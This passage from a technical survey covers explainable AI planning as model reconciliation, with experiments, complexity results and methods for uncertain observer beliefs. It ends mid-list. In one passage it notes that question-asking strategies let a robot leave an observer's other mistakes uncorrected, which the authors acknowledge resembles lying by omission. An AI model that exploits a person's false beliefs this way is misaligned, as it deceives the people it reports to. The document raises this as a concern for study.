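Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the effect of prices on the rescue map, where each move costs 10 and passing the door costs 20. Their two plans compare as follows, with c again the price of a message:

| Route | Cost of the route | Messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the robot's optimal route, through P2 and P3 | 80 | 2 | 80 + 2c |
| through the door at P8 | 100 | 1 | 100 + c |

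(The second plan in the paper leaves out the move from P14 to P18, which the robot has to make to reach P17.)

The door route adds 20 to the cost of moving and saves one message, so it is worth taking only when c, the cost of a message, is more than 20. At c = 10, the robot takes its optimal route, for a total of 100 instead of 110. At c = 20, both routes total 120. At c = 30, the door route is better, at 130 against 140.

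The door route presumably needs only the message about P16–P17, because the commander sees the robot open the door and learns that it is unlocked. The test includes corrections made by physical actions, so the door is already unlocked in her model when the planner compares routes. If the robot also had to tell her about the door, the door route would have a total cost of 100 + 2c and would be worse than the optimal route for every value of c.

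The theorem about low-cost messages does not apply to this version of the problem because it assumes that only messages can change the commander's model. Even without the informative door, its guarantee would end well before c = 20. The door route costs 100, so the gap is at most 20. The map has three possible corrections, and the three messages together would have to cost less than 20, or less than about 6.7 each.

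### The comparison in five domains

In *Planning with Explanatory Actions*, the earlier version of their 2019 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues compare the new search with the old one, which explains a fixed plan by searching through corrected models. They ran each search in a basic form and a modified form. The modified new search adds the extra term to the heuristic, and the modified old search tries only corrections likely to affect the comparison between plans.

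The experiments used five domains from the International Planning Competition. Each domain had three versions of the observer's model, created by making ten random changes to the original, or five in Gripper and Driverlog. Testing each version on five problems gave 15 cases per domain. The agent could send messages only at the start of the plan, and a message cost twice as much as an ordinary action. All four programs used the h^max heuristic and had 30 minutes per case.

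The table gives the number of cases solved out of 15 and, in brackets, the average time in seconds. A case that ran out of time counts as 1,800 seconds.

| Domain | New search | New search with extra term | Model-space search | Model-space search with selected corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 (554) | 13 (440) | 7 (1,130) | 7 (1,110) |
| Elevator | 15 (51) | 15 (52) | 1 (1,691) | 3 (1,610) |
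| Gripper | 5 (1,293) | 5 (1,278) | 6 (1,228) | 6 (1,243) |
| Driverlog | 3 (1,558) | 3 (1,573) | 2 (1,583) | 3 (1,507) |
| Satellite | 1 (1,749) | 1 (1,765) | 0 (1,800) | 0 (1,800) |

Each form of the new search solved 37 of the 75 cases, while the old search solved 16 in its basic form and 19 in the other. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the Elevator and Blocksworld domains. In the other three domains, the new search solved nine cases in total and the old one eight or nine, depending on the form.

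The average times mostly reflect how many cases timed out. In Blocksworld, the new search solved almost twice as many cases as the basic old one, which is a real improvement. Its average time was also about half as long, but excluding timeouts, both took about six minutes per solved case. The table does not show that the new search was faster on cases that both could solve.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the old search did better in Gripper because there were only five differences, which gave a good heuristic less opportunity to help. Consistent with this, Driverlog also had five differences and the results there were nearly even. But Satellite had ten, and the new search solved only one case. Five domains are too few to show how much the number of differences matters, because the domains differ in so many other ways. The extra term in the heuristic cut the average time in Blocksworld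 by about a fifth and made almost no difference elsewhere, a smaller effect than the researchers had expected.

The two methods may not have been solving quite the same problem. The old search has to explain the agent's optimal plan, while the new one is certain to do so only when message costs are low enough. In Blocksworld, an agent can always waste two actions by picking up a block and putting it back, so the optimality gap is at most the cost of two actions. In this experiment, each of the ten possible messages cost as much as two actions. The new search could therefore return a longer plan with a shorter explanation, and finish sooner by doing so. The comparison also leaves out MEGA\*, which chooses a plan and its explanation together and would have been a closer comparison for the new search.

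In the revised paper of November 2019, Sreedharan and colleagues report that the new search solved two Satellite cases instead of one, while the old search solved none. The results for Elevator (15 solved by the new search, 1 by the old) and Gripper (5 and 6) are unchanged. Some of the average times are as high as 3,600 seconds, which is impossible under the limit of 30 minutes per case that the paper still gives. A limit of one hour would explain the longer times, and perhaps the additional solved case.

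Sreedharan and colleagues summarize their work more confidently than these results justify. In their plain-language account they describe a "major computational advantage", and in the abstract of the 2020 conference version they also claim an advantage over the earlier searches. The claim is fair for Elevator, but across all five domains the new search failed to solve about half the cases in the time allowed. In the abstract of the 2024 journal article, they add that the compilation avoids the burden of searching through the differences between the models. This is true when the planner only has to find a plan that works in both models, but if it also has to find the best plan in the observer's model, it may still need a separate planning run for each set of corrections it tries.

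## What "no harder than classical planning" means

The claim that planning for an observer is "no harder" than classical planning rests on a theorem in the 2019 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues. The theorem belongs to complexity theory, which groups problems by how fast the computation needed to solve them can grow, in the worst case, as their descriptions get longer. Two problems in the same group can still take very different amounts of time on the same machine, so the theorem can be correct even though the new planner often ran out of time in the paper's experiments.

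### Classes of problems

Complexity theorists work with yes-or-no questions, so "find a plan" becomes "is there a plan?", and "find the smallest explanation" becomes "is there an explanation with k corrections?" An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the questions such an algorithm can answer. Checking whether a given plan works is in P, because the agent only has to run through it once.

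NP contains the questions where a "yes" has short evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. "Does this problem have a plan with at most 50 actions?" is in NP, because such a plan proves that it does. Finding the plan may take very long, but checking it does not. coNP contains the questions where a "no" has such evidence. "Is this 50-action plan the shortest?" is in coNP, because a shorter plan would prove that it isn't.

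Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p") contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all replies, a quick test succeeds?" Formally, the answer for an input x is yes exactly when

∃u ∀v T(x, u, v) = 1,

where T is a polynomial-time test, and the choice u and the reply v are at most polynomially longer than x.

Explaining a plan fits this form. Suppose the operator of the Fetch robot expects a three-step plan, and the robot has to determine whether a single correction to her model would make its four-step plan the best one in that model. The choice is a correction, such as the rule that moving requires a tucked arm. The replies are all the sequences of up to three actions, and the test is whether the sequence fails in the corrected model. One sequence that succeeds is enough to rule out the correction, but confirming it means showing that every sequence fails. If the robot has five actions,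 there are 125 sequences of three actions and over 244 million sequences of twelve.

Adding more alternations ("there is a choice such that for all replies there is a choice …") gives a series of larger classes, which together form the polynomial hierarchy. They all lie within PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The classes are nested as P ⊆ NP ⊆ Σ₂ᵖ ⊆ PSPACE. Most researchers expect them all to be different, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE. If NP equaled Σ₂ᵖ, or Σ₂ᵖ equaled PSPACE, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning it would have only finitely many distinct levels. Claims that one of these problems is harder than another therefore carry the condition "unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses".

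The hardest problems in a class are called complete. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class has a polynomial-time translation into it.

### Classical planning is already very hard

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete.

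Planning belongs to PSPACE even though a plan can be far longer than the problem's description. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes a few lines to describe and 1,048,575 moves to solve. An algorithm can find out whether a plan exists without writing it down. It repeatedly guesses an action, works out the new state, discards the old one and adds 1 to a counter. With n fluents there are only 2ⁿ states, so a plan with more than 2ⁿ − 1 actions must visit some state twice and can be shortened. The algorithm can therefore stop after 2ⁿ − 1 actions. The state and the counter take about n bits each. Real computers cannot guess correctly every time, but Savitch proved in 1970 that an algorithm without guesses can do the same work with at most about the square of the memory.

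In the other direction, one can describe any computer with limited memory as a planning problem. The fluents record what is in the memory, each action carries out one step of the program, and the goal is for the program to answer yes. A planner that was fast on every planning problem could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

Whether a limit on plan length helps depends on how the limit is written. In binary, the number 5 is 101, and in unary it is 11111. A limit of one million takes only 20 binary digits, so a short input can still allow a plan that is far too long to serve as evidence. In unary the same limit takes a million marks, so the plan is no longer than the input. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification*, state that deciding whether there is a plan with at most k actions is PSPACE-complete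 if k is in binary and NP-complete if k is in unary. They add that unary is probably closer to what a user has in mind, since someone who raises the limit usually adds one or two steps rather than doubling it.

### The 2019 theorem, premise by premise

By the 2019 theorem, finding a valid solution to an expectation-aware planning problem is PSPACE-complete when both models are classical planning problems.

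The first half shows that the problem is at least as hard as planning. If the observer's model is the same as the agent's, there is nothing to explain, and the problem is an ordinary planning problem. Any method for the general problem can therefore solve ordinary planning.

The second half shows that it is no harder. The compiled problem, with its belief copies, switches and messages, is only a fixed multiple longer than the two models it comes from. It uses conditional effects and either-or preconditions, which Bylander's planning problems do not. But an algorithm can still work out the next state quickly, and guessing one action at a time still works.

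An even shorter proof shows how weak the theorem is. If the agent sends every correction, any plan that works in its own model also works in the observer's. Deciding whether the expectation-aware problem has a valid solution is therefore the same as deciding whether the agent's own planning problem has one, whatever the observer believes.

The compilation is needed once there is a limit on the total cost of acting and explaining, because sending every correction may exceed that limit. A plan for the compiled problem includes its messages, so an algorithm can guess the plan one step at a time and keep a running total of the cost. Deciding whether any plan stays within the limit is therefore also in PSPACE, and this question is closer to what a designer wants to know.

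The theorem depends on three premises. The most important is the weaker standard that the plan only has to work in the observer's corrected model.

The next premise is that M_H is part of the input. The theorem excludes the computation needed to find out what the observer believes, and it does not apply to an agent that is unsure of those beliefs.

The last is that the models are propositional, with every fluent and action written out separately. Designers usually write templates, such as "move from A to B", and let a program fill in the places. On a map with 18 waypoints, that template stands for 306 moves if the robot can go directly between any two of them. A template with six blanks and 20 possible objects for each stands for 64 million actions. The written-out problem can be exponentially longer than the templates, and Lin and colleagues report that deciding whether a plan exists is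 EXPSPACE-complete when the input consists of templates, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the input. The compilation works through the models one action at a time, so a version for templates seems possible. "No harder than classical planning" might then remain true, but classical planning would be much harder with templates as input.

### Explaining a plan that is already fixed

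Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) studied the older problem in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*. In that problem, the agent has already chosen an optimal plan and looks for a small explanation that makes the plan optimal in the observer's model too. Two of them had also worked on the 2019 theorem, and they remark that it leaves out how hard it is to show that a plan is optimal, which is central to the older problem.

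An explanation always exists, since the agent can list every difference, so the only difficulty is keeping it short. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati therefore ask whether there is an explanation with exactly k corrections. They prove that this question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when every action costs 1.

Asking whether exactly k corrections work differs slightly from asking whether at most k do, because adding a true correction can spoil an explanation that works, as the torso rule does for the Fetch. A "yes" for one k therefore does not guarantee a "yes" for the next. To find the smallest explanation, the agent can ask about 0 corrections, then 1, then 2, and stop at the first "yes".

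To show that the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, they translate it into a logical formula:

∃X, Z ∀Y: φ₁(X) ∧ ¬φ₂(X, Y) ∧ φ₃(X, Z).

- X records which corrections the agent sends. It has k slots with one variable per model difference in each, so k·m variables in all, and φ₁ limits each slot to one correction.
- Y describes a possible shorter plan. The formula φ₂ is true if that plan reaches the goal in the corrected model, so ¬φ₂ requires it to fail.
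- Z describes the course of the agent's own plan, and φ₃ is true if that plan works in the corrected model.

Describing a plan in logic takes one variable for every fluent and every action at each time step, so a ten-step plan in a problem with 20 fluents and 30 actions takes about 500 variables. The corrections work much like the switches in the compiled planning problem. For instance, if the observer wrongly believes that an action has a precondition, the clause for that precondition applies only if none of the k slots contains the correction that removes it.

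As described, φ₁ stops the agent from putting two corrections in one slot but lets it leave a slot empty or repeat a correction, so strictly speaking the formula tests for at most k corrections. A few more clauses would fix this without changing the complexity class.

### Why no easier class will do

The other direction of the proof has to show that explaining a plan is at least as hard as every other problem in Σ₂ᵖ. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati start with a problem known to be complete for the class, which is to decide whether a logical formula with two groups of variables has a setting of the first group that makes it true for every setting of the second. They build two planning models and a plan such that an explanation of a certain size exists exactly when such a setting exists.

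A tiny formula is enough to show the method:

∃x ∀y: (x and y) or (x and not y).

The answer is yes, because if x is true, one of the two parts is true whatever y is. (The real proof uses parts with three items each.)

In the agent's model, x is true. The observer thinks that x is false and that the agent has two tokens, which do not exist. The agent has a plan with five steps, four of them preparation and the fifth reaching the goal, and this plan works in both models. In the observer's model there may also be a shortcut:

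1. The agent may set y to true, or leave it false.
2. For each part of the formula, it takes an action that is possible only if that part is false. After the first of these actions it can no longer change y.
3. It uses a token to reach the goal.

The shortcut takes at most four steps, so the five-step plan is optimal for the observer only if the shortcut is impossible. The question is whether one correction can make it impossible.

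| Correction | What the observer then believes | Can the agent take the shortcut in her model? |
|---|---|---|
| x is true | one part of the formula is true, whatever y is | no, so this is an explanation |
| the first token does not exist | x is false, so both parts are false | yes, in three steps, with the second token |
| the second token does not exist | x is false, so both parts are false | yes, in three steps, with the first token |

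The choice of corrections stands for "there is an x", and the search for a shortcut stands for "for every y". If the formula were only "x and y", the answer would be no. No choice of corrections would explain the plan, because the agent could leave y false and take the shortcut.

Telling the observer that there are no tokens would also rule out the shortcut, whatever the formula. To prevent this, there is always one more token than there are variables in the first group, so an explanation of the permitted size can't remove them all. If the right setting makes only some of the variables true, the agent can also mention a few tokens to bring the explanation up to the required size.

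The two models in this construction have identical actions and goals and differ only in the initial state. Explaining a plan to a commander who is wrong only about which corridors are blocked is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as explaining it to one who is also wrong about how the robot works. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) proves a related point, that any difference in preconditions, effects or goals can be turned into a difference in the initial state by adding a fluent that records whether that precondition, effect or goal is in force.

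### Easier than planning, harder than finding a short plan

Explaining an optimal plan is easier than finding any plan at all (Σ₂ᵖ lies below PSPACE) because the plan is part of the input. If the plan has a million steps, the input is at least a million steps long, and every rival plan that matters is shorter. The algorithm therefore never has to consider plans exponentially longer than its input, which are what make general planning so hard. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair.

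A fairer comparison may be with planning under a length limit written in unary, where the input is also as long as the plan. That problem is NP-complete, so explaining is harder unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A search for a short plan can stop when it finds one, but a search for an explanation has to choose corrections and then rule out every shorter plan. Lin and colleagues prove that ruling out shorter plans is coNP-complete by itself, even for a single model.

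Explanations that only have to make a plan work are easier. In *Change the World – How Hard Can That Be?*, Lin and Bercher (2021) studied how to repair a planning model so that a given plan becomes valid. This problem is NP-complete in most cases and in P in a few, whether any repair will do or only one with the fewest changes. It is in NP because a proposed list of changes can be checked by running through the plan once. Their repairs can be any changes to the model, whereas an explanation may only contain things that are true according to M_R. The same check still works, so deciding whether k true corrections would make a given plan work in the observer's model is also in NP.

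The step up to Σ₂ᵖ matters less in practice when explanations are small. With ten differences there are 1,024 possible sets of corrections, but only 176 with at most three. If a designer limits explanations to three corrections, the number of sets grows only as the cube of the number of differences. A "no" answer can then be proved by showing, for each set, either a better plan or that the agent's plan fails after those corrections, and the whole proof has a manageable length. That puts the question in coNP, the same class as checking whether one plan is optimal. Many of the explanations in the published experiments contained three corrections or fewer, so choosing the corrections is often a smaller obstacle than checking optimality.

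Lin and colleagues show that accepting a plan that is almost the best does not change the complexity class of the check. To confirm that a 50-step plan is within five steps of the best, an algorithm has to rule out every plan with fewer than 45 steps, which is the same kind of task as ruling out every plan with fewer than 50.

Another option is to require only that the plan has no useless steps. An algorithm can quickly check whether any single action is unnecessary by trying the plan without each one in turn. But some plans contain a group of actions that is useless only as a whole, such as opening a door and closing it again. According to Lin and colleagues, deciding whether a plan can be shortened by dropping such groups is NP-complete. *Is This Plan Necessarily Redundant?* covers the problem of deciding, when the model is unknown, whether there is any model in which a given plan has no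 useless steps. If there is none, the plan would look wasteful to every possible observer. This problem is in P when only single actions count and the model can be as large as necessary. It becomes NP-complete when there is a polynomial limit on the number of fluents.

### Choosing the plan and requiring it to be the best

The 2019 theorem covers choosing a plan and corrections together but not optimality, while the 2022 theorem covers optimality only for a plan already chosen. MEGA\* addresses the combined problem of whether there is a plan and a set of corrections, with a total cost of at most c, such that the plan works in M_R and is optimal in the observer's corrected model.

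Neither paper answers this question, but a short argument from standard results shows that it is also in PSPACE:

1. Guess the corrections E. This takes m bits of memory.
2. Find the cost of the best plan in M_H + E. This is a series of questions of the form "is there a plan that costs at most c′?", each of which is in PSPACE, and the algorithm can reuse the same memory for all of them.
3. Guess a plan one action at a time. After each action, update the state in M_R, the state in M_H + E and the cost so far, and forget the earlier states.
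4. Answer yes if both states satisfy their goals, the plan's cost is equal to the cost found in step 2, and the total including the messages is at most c.

The algorithm stores only one set of corrections, two states and a few numbers at a time. A plan that is optimal in M_H + E never visits the same state of that model twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps and its cost can be stored in polynomially many bits. The algorithm makes guesses, but by Savitch's theorem the problem is still in PSPACE. It is also at least as hard as classical planning, which is the special case where the two models are the same and the cost limit is too high to matter. The combined problem is therefore PSPACE-complete, as classical planning is, and in this sense even balanced planning is no harder.

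But PSPACE is too large a class to show the difference between the two standards, which reappears when plans are short enough to write down. Suppose every action costs 1, and both the length of the plan and the number of corrections are limited, with the length limit written in unary. If the plan only has to work in both models, the question is NP-complete. It belongs to NP because an algorithm can check a the plan and the corrections by running the plan once in each model. If the plan also has to be optimal in the corrected model, the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It belongs to Σ₂ᵖ because one can choose the corrections and the plan and then test every shorter plan. It is Σ₂ᵖ-hard because the construction with the tokens still works. The agent's model has no tokens, so the agent has to use the long plan. It can do the preparation in any order, but it can't avoid the hard part by choosing a different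 plan.

This is probably the more informative comparison for robots that carry out plans of tens or hundreds of steps. Requiring that the observer can follow the plan leaves the problem in the same complexity class as finding a short plan, but requiring that she can see no better plan moves it up a level.

| Question | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given plan work? | P | Lin and colleagues |
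| Is there a plan? | PSPACE-complete | Bylander |
| Is there a plan with at most k actions, k in binary? | PSPACE-complete | Bylander |
| Is there a plan with at most k actions, k in unary? | NP-complete | Lin and colleagues |
| Is a given plan optimal? | coNP-complete | Lin and colleagues |
| Can changes to a model make a given plan work? | NP-complete in most cases | Lin and Bercher |
| Does a given optimal plan have an explanation? | always yes | Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati |
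| Does it have one with exactly k corrections? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati |
| Is there a plan and corrections such that the plan works in both models? | PSPACE-complete | Sreedharan and colleagues |
| The same, with short plans only | NP-complete | argument above |
| Is there a plan and corrections within a cost limit such that the plan is optimal for the observer? | PSPACE-complete | argument above |
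| The same, with short plans and a limit on the number of corrections | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | argument above |

### The same class, different amounts of work

A polynomial-time translation can make a problem several times longer, or even square its length, without changing its complexity class. The time needed to solve the problem can grow much more than its length does.

| Approach | Fluents | States |
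|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning in M_R | 20 | 2²⁰, about a million |
| Search through corrected models | 20 in each of up to 2¹⁰ models | up to 2³⁰, about a billion |
| Compiled problem | 20 + 20 belief copies + 10 switches + 2 markers = 52 | up to 2⁵², about 4.5 quadrillion |

The compiled problem has 2.6 times as many fluents as the original and about four billion times as many possible states. On these figures, searching through corrected models looks about four million times better.

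The figures are upper limits, though, and most of the states in the compiled problem can never occur. Suppose the two models agree about every action and all ten differences are in the initial state, so that the belief copies can serve as the switches. Any action that sets a fluent also sets its belief copy to the same value, so reality and the observer's beliefs can differ only on the ten fluents where they differed at the start. That leaves at most 2²⁰ · 2¹⁰ = 2³⁰ combinations, no more than in the search through models. If the models differ about the effects of actions, more combinations can occur, because new disagreements can arise during the plan.

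A search through models starts over in each model it examines, whereas a planner working on the compiled problem runs once. The planner's heuristic can compare a message with a detour at any point, and it may never examine most sets of corrections. This is a plausible reason for the compiled search's large lead in the Elevator domain, although the optimality checks reduce the advantage.

Complexity classes are also a poor guide to how hard particular domains are. In BlocksWorld, a robot can always put every block on the table and then build the towers it needs, so finding some plan is easy, while finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. If the robot also has to allow for an observer, it can send every correction first and then move the blocks in the same way, so finding a valid solution is still easy. The hard part is finding one with little explanation or few wasted moves.

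The most recent results show that complexity class and running time are only loosely connected. Sreedharan and Bercher translate the search for an explanation of a fixed plan into two other kinds of planning problem. One is Stackelberg planning, in which a leader acts first and a follower then tries to reach its own goal. The leader picks the corrections and carries out the agent's plan. The follower reaches its goal if that plan fails or if it can find a shorter one, so the corrections are an explanation if the follower cannot reach its goal. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ have the same structure, in which some choice must succeed against every possible reply. Sreedharan and Bercher cite *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) for the result that Stackelberg planning problems are in PSPACE in general and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the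 plans have a fixed size.

The other translation uses planning with actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The uncertain outcomes cover every possible shorter plan, and the planner must find a strategy that succeeds in every case. Problems of this kind are in EXPTIME, a class that contains PSPACE, but researchers have spent much longer developing planners for them.

Sreedharan and Bercher allow richer models than the 2022 paper did, with conditional effects and either-or preconditions. One of their theorems places the resulting explanation problem in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, but they describe this as still unproven in their discussion of related work. Their proof sketch looks sound, since it only needs a logical encoding of plans for the richer models, and they cite one of polynomial size.

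They tested both translations on 100 cases from four domains, with five differences between the models and 30 minutes per case. The Stackelberg version solved all 100, and the version with uncertain outcomes solved 18. The hitting-set method of Vasileiou and colleagues solved 70. The plain search through corrected models also solved all 100, and was faster on average than the Stackelberg version for ten of the 20 underlying planning problems. In the largest problem, with 12,512 actions, the plain search took 50 seconds on average and the Stackelberg version took 328. In the smallest BlocksWorld problem, the plain search took 11 seconds and the Stackelberg version took 1.5.

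Sreedharan and Bercher attribute the plain search's good performance to short explanations, which averaged between one and 3.6 corrections. With five differences, the search also never has to examine more than 32 models. With 20 differences there could be over a million, and we can't tell from the experiment how the two methods would compare there.

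## When the agent does not know what the observer believes

Every planner so far treats its estimate of the observer's model, M_H, as exact, so its guarantees hold only if the observer's beliefs match that estimate exactly.

### What a wrong estimate does

On the rescue map, the robot has to correct two of the commander's beliefs to explain its best route: that fire blocks P2–P3 and that P16–P17 is clear. Suppose messages are cheap enough for the robot to keep to this route, but its estimate of what she believes, or what she believes herself, differs from this in one place:

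| Mistake in the estimate | What the robot tells her | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She supposedly knows that P2–P3 is clear, but does not | P16–P17 is blocked | The robot seems to be heading into a fire |
| She supposedly knows that P16–P17 is blocked, but does not | P2–P3 is clear | She can follow the route but thinks the one through P16 is better |
| She supposedly thinks that P16–P17 is clear, but knows it is blocked | both | One message tells her nothing new |

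A mistake about what the commander believes can also change the route. Suppose each message has a cost of 30. The robot expects its best route to need two messages, so it goes through the door at P8 instead, for a total cost of 130. But if the commander already knows that P2–P3 is clear, the best route needs only one message and has a total cost of 110. The robot's plan then costs 20 more than necessary, and once the commander hears that P16–P17 is blocked, she wonders why the robot didn't go through P2.

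An agent that is unsure what the observer believes has some reason to explain too much. If it omits a correction she needs, the plan can look impossible to her, whereas an unneeded correction takes up her time but leaves her model unchanged.

### Covering every possible model

The Arizona State group published a method for doing this safely in 2018. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) describes it in full. The agent divides the features of M_H into certain ones, which it knows are there, and possible ones, which may or may not be. With k possible features, the observer might have any of 2ᵏ models. A conformant explanation is a single set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in all of them.

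Testing every model separately would take up to 2ᵏ planning runs for each set of corrections. Two models are enough:

- M_max, the most permissive, has every possible initial fact and add effect, and none of the possible preconditions, delete effects or goals.
- M_min, the least permissive, has every possible precondition, delete effect and goal, and none of the possible initial facts or add effects.

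A plan that works in M_min works in every other model, because the others require less and provide more. No model has a lower-cost plan than the best one in M_max, because any plan that works in another model also works in M_max. A plan that works in M_min and is optimal in M_max is therefore optimal in all 2ᵏ models. Conversely, any plan that is optimal in all the models passes this test, because M_min and M_max are among them.

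If the robot does not know what the commander believes about P2–P3, P16–P17 and the door at P8, there are eight possible models. In M_max both paths are clear and the door is unlocked, and in M_min both paths are blocked and the door is locked.

| Corrections | The robot's route in M_min | The robot's route in M_max |
|---|---|---|
| none | impossible | works, but the route through P16 is better |
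| P2–P3 is clear | works | works, but the route through P16 is better |
| P16–P17 is blocked | impossible | best |
| both | works | best |

Two corrections are enough for all eight models, and the robot doesn't have to mention the door. But the commander may already know one or both of these facts. In one of the group's examples, the robot is unsure about four features, which gives sixteen models. Its conformant explanation has three corrections, one of which the commander already knew.

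Each set of corrections still takes only one optimal-planning run, in M_max, and one quick check, in M_min. The computational price is that there are more sets to try. Every possible feature is a candidate for correction, because either M_min or M_max disagrees with M_R about it. With d certain differences and k possible features, there are up to 2ᵈ⁺ᵏ sets. (The published pseudocode leaves out corrections that add a feature the observer may already have, but the text and examples include them.)

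This method explains a plan that is already fixed, but the bounds would also help an agent that is still choosing one. If the plan only has to work for the observer, the agent can plan as though her model were M_min, and the plan will work in every possible model. If the plan also has to be the best, the agent must apply its corrections to M_max as well and compare the plan with the best one there. This kind of uncertainty makes explanations longer, but planning for the observer stays in PSPACE in both cases.

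An agent can also accept an explanation that isn't certain to work. If each possible feature has a probability, the robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that the commander knows P16–P17 is blocked, and a 0.5 probability that the commander knows P2–P3 is clear. Saying nothing then has a robustness of 0.45, saying only that P2–P3 is clear has 0.9, and saying both has 1. The agent can't get these intermediate values from the two bounds, so it may have to plan in many of the 2ᵏ models. The calculation also assumes that the features are independent, which is doubtful here because a commander with an up-to-date map would know both facts.

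### Several observers at once

The same method works for a group. It treats features that all the observers' models share as certain and features that only some have as possible. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that must collect tools from a colleague inside the building and then gather data at P5. The commander outside wrongly thinks P1–P9 is clear and P2–P3 is closed. The colleague makes the same two mistakes and also wrongly thinks P4–P5 is blocked. The robot sends both of them the same three corrections, although the commander already knows about P4–P5. Separate explanations would spare her the unneeded correction, but they take more computation and can leave teammates with different understandings of the task.

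For a group, the bounds can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a tunnel is flooded at both ends, and one observer knows only about the north end while another knows only about the south. Neither expects the robot to use the tunnel, but M_max combines their mistakes into a model where both ends are clear, so the robot has to explain why it is avoiding the tunnel.

### Asking before explaining

The agent can also ask the observer what she believes. In a conditional explanation, it decides at each step whether to correct her or ask about one possible feature, and her answer determines what it does next.

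In the group's sixteen-model example, the robot can ask the commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, its plan is already the best in every remaining model, and it can stop. If she doesn't, it has to give the full explanation of three corrections.

To find such a strategy, the agent uses AO\*, a search method for problems in which some branches are its own choices and others are outcomes it has to be ready for. The standard version adds up the costs of both possible answers. With a cost of 1 per question or correction, asking scores 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 and simply explaining scores 3, so the robot would never ask. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore discount the more expensive answer by a factor γ:

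1 + min(0, 3) + γ · max(0, 3) = 1 + 3γ.

The robot now asks when γ is below 2/3. With the discount, AO\* is no longer guaranteed to find an optimal strategy, and the discount doesn't depend on how likely each answer is. If the probability that the commander knows about the path is q, asking first takes 1 + 3(1 − q) messages on average, which is fewer than three when q is above 1/3. An agent that has probabilities for the possible features could use this calculation instead of the discount.

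Planning the questions also takes more computation. Each possible feature can be unresolved, present or absent, so k features give up to 3ᵏ combinations to consider rather than 2ᵏ. With ten features, that is up to 59,049 instead of 1,024.

A faster version makes assumptions about the observer's beliefs as it searches, and checks them with her only after it has found an explanation. If she contradicts an assumption, it discards the affected branches and continues searching. This version produces an answer earlier, but doesn't guarantee the smallest explanation.

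All these versions rely on the observer to report her beliefs correctly. They also let the agent take advantage of what she does not know, by asking only enough to learn that it can leave her other mistakes uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could see this as lying by omission.

### Learning which corrections help

Listing possible features requires some idea of where the observer might be wrong. In 2019 the group proposed a method for agents that have no such idea but can collect people's reactions. Sreedharan and colleagues' book describes a version for classical planning in which a classifier learns from people's labels which steps they will find understandable, as in the earlier work on explicable plans. Here, people also receive messages about the robot's model, so the predictions depend on which messages they have received. The agent then looks for the least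 burdensome set of messages after which the classifier predicts that every step of its plan will make sense.

The agent no longer has to solve a planning problem to test a set of messages, only run the classifier on each step. But it doesn't know which facts people get wrong, so it has to consider messages about any fact in its own model. With 100 such facts, there are 166,751 sets of up to three messages, while a robot that knew it differed from the commander on three facts would have eight sets to try.

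The method does not prove that the plan is the best one in the observer's model, or even that it works there. Even if the classifier classifies 95% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, it gets every step of a ten-step plan right only about 60% of the time. The classifier also learns from one group of people, so it can only help others who think much as they do.

If there are no reactions to learn from, the agent can assume that the observer's model is a simplified version of its own, with some fluents missing. For example, an observer who never thinks about doors believes that a robot in the hall can go straight into the ward. Removing fluents never makes a working plan fail, so the robot does not need to defend its own plan. It waits for the observer to suggest an alternative, then introduces the fewest fluents that show why the alternative fails, in this case "door open".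 The explanation still works if she knows more than the robot assumed, but it refutes only the alternatives she mentions. If she has false beliefs rather than just missing fluents, the robot's own plan may also look wrong to her, and she has to ask about that separately.

### Language models in place of a stored model

People rarely list their beliefs as features, but they do say things like "why can't you pick up the cup?" Two recent projects use language models to infer from such remarks where a person's beliefs differ from a robot's.

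*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the robot is right. The person and the robot each begin with some of the facts about a shared task. A conversation starts when the person interrupts, or when the robot sees her do something unexpected and asks why. A language model then identifies which of them is missing a fact and what that fact is. If the robot is missing it, another language model updates the robot's planning model. If the person is missing it, the robot tells her the fact and asks her to repeat it in her own words. The process ends when each can predict the other's behaviour closely enough.

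In the earlier methods, a correction was true if it agreed with M_R. That definition fails when M_R itself may be wrong. There is also no guarantee that the language model will identify the right fact or the smallest set of facts. Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment in which people and a robot prepare a dinner party, but they report no results. Participants would start with incomplete beliefs but no false ones, so the experiment would not test the harder case, in which someone has to give up a belief.

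The system in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* has been through more testing. It runs on a wheelchair with a robot arm and answers questions about why the robot cannot do something. A language model works through the robot's records in a fixed order:

1. Does the robot recognise this kind of object at all?
2. Is the action in fact available? If so, there is nothing to explain.
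3. Has the robot located such an object nearby?
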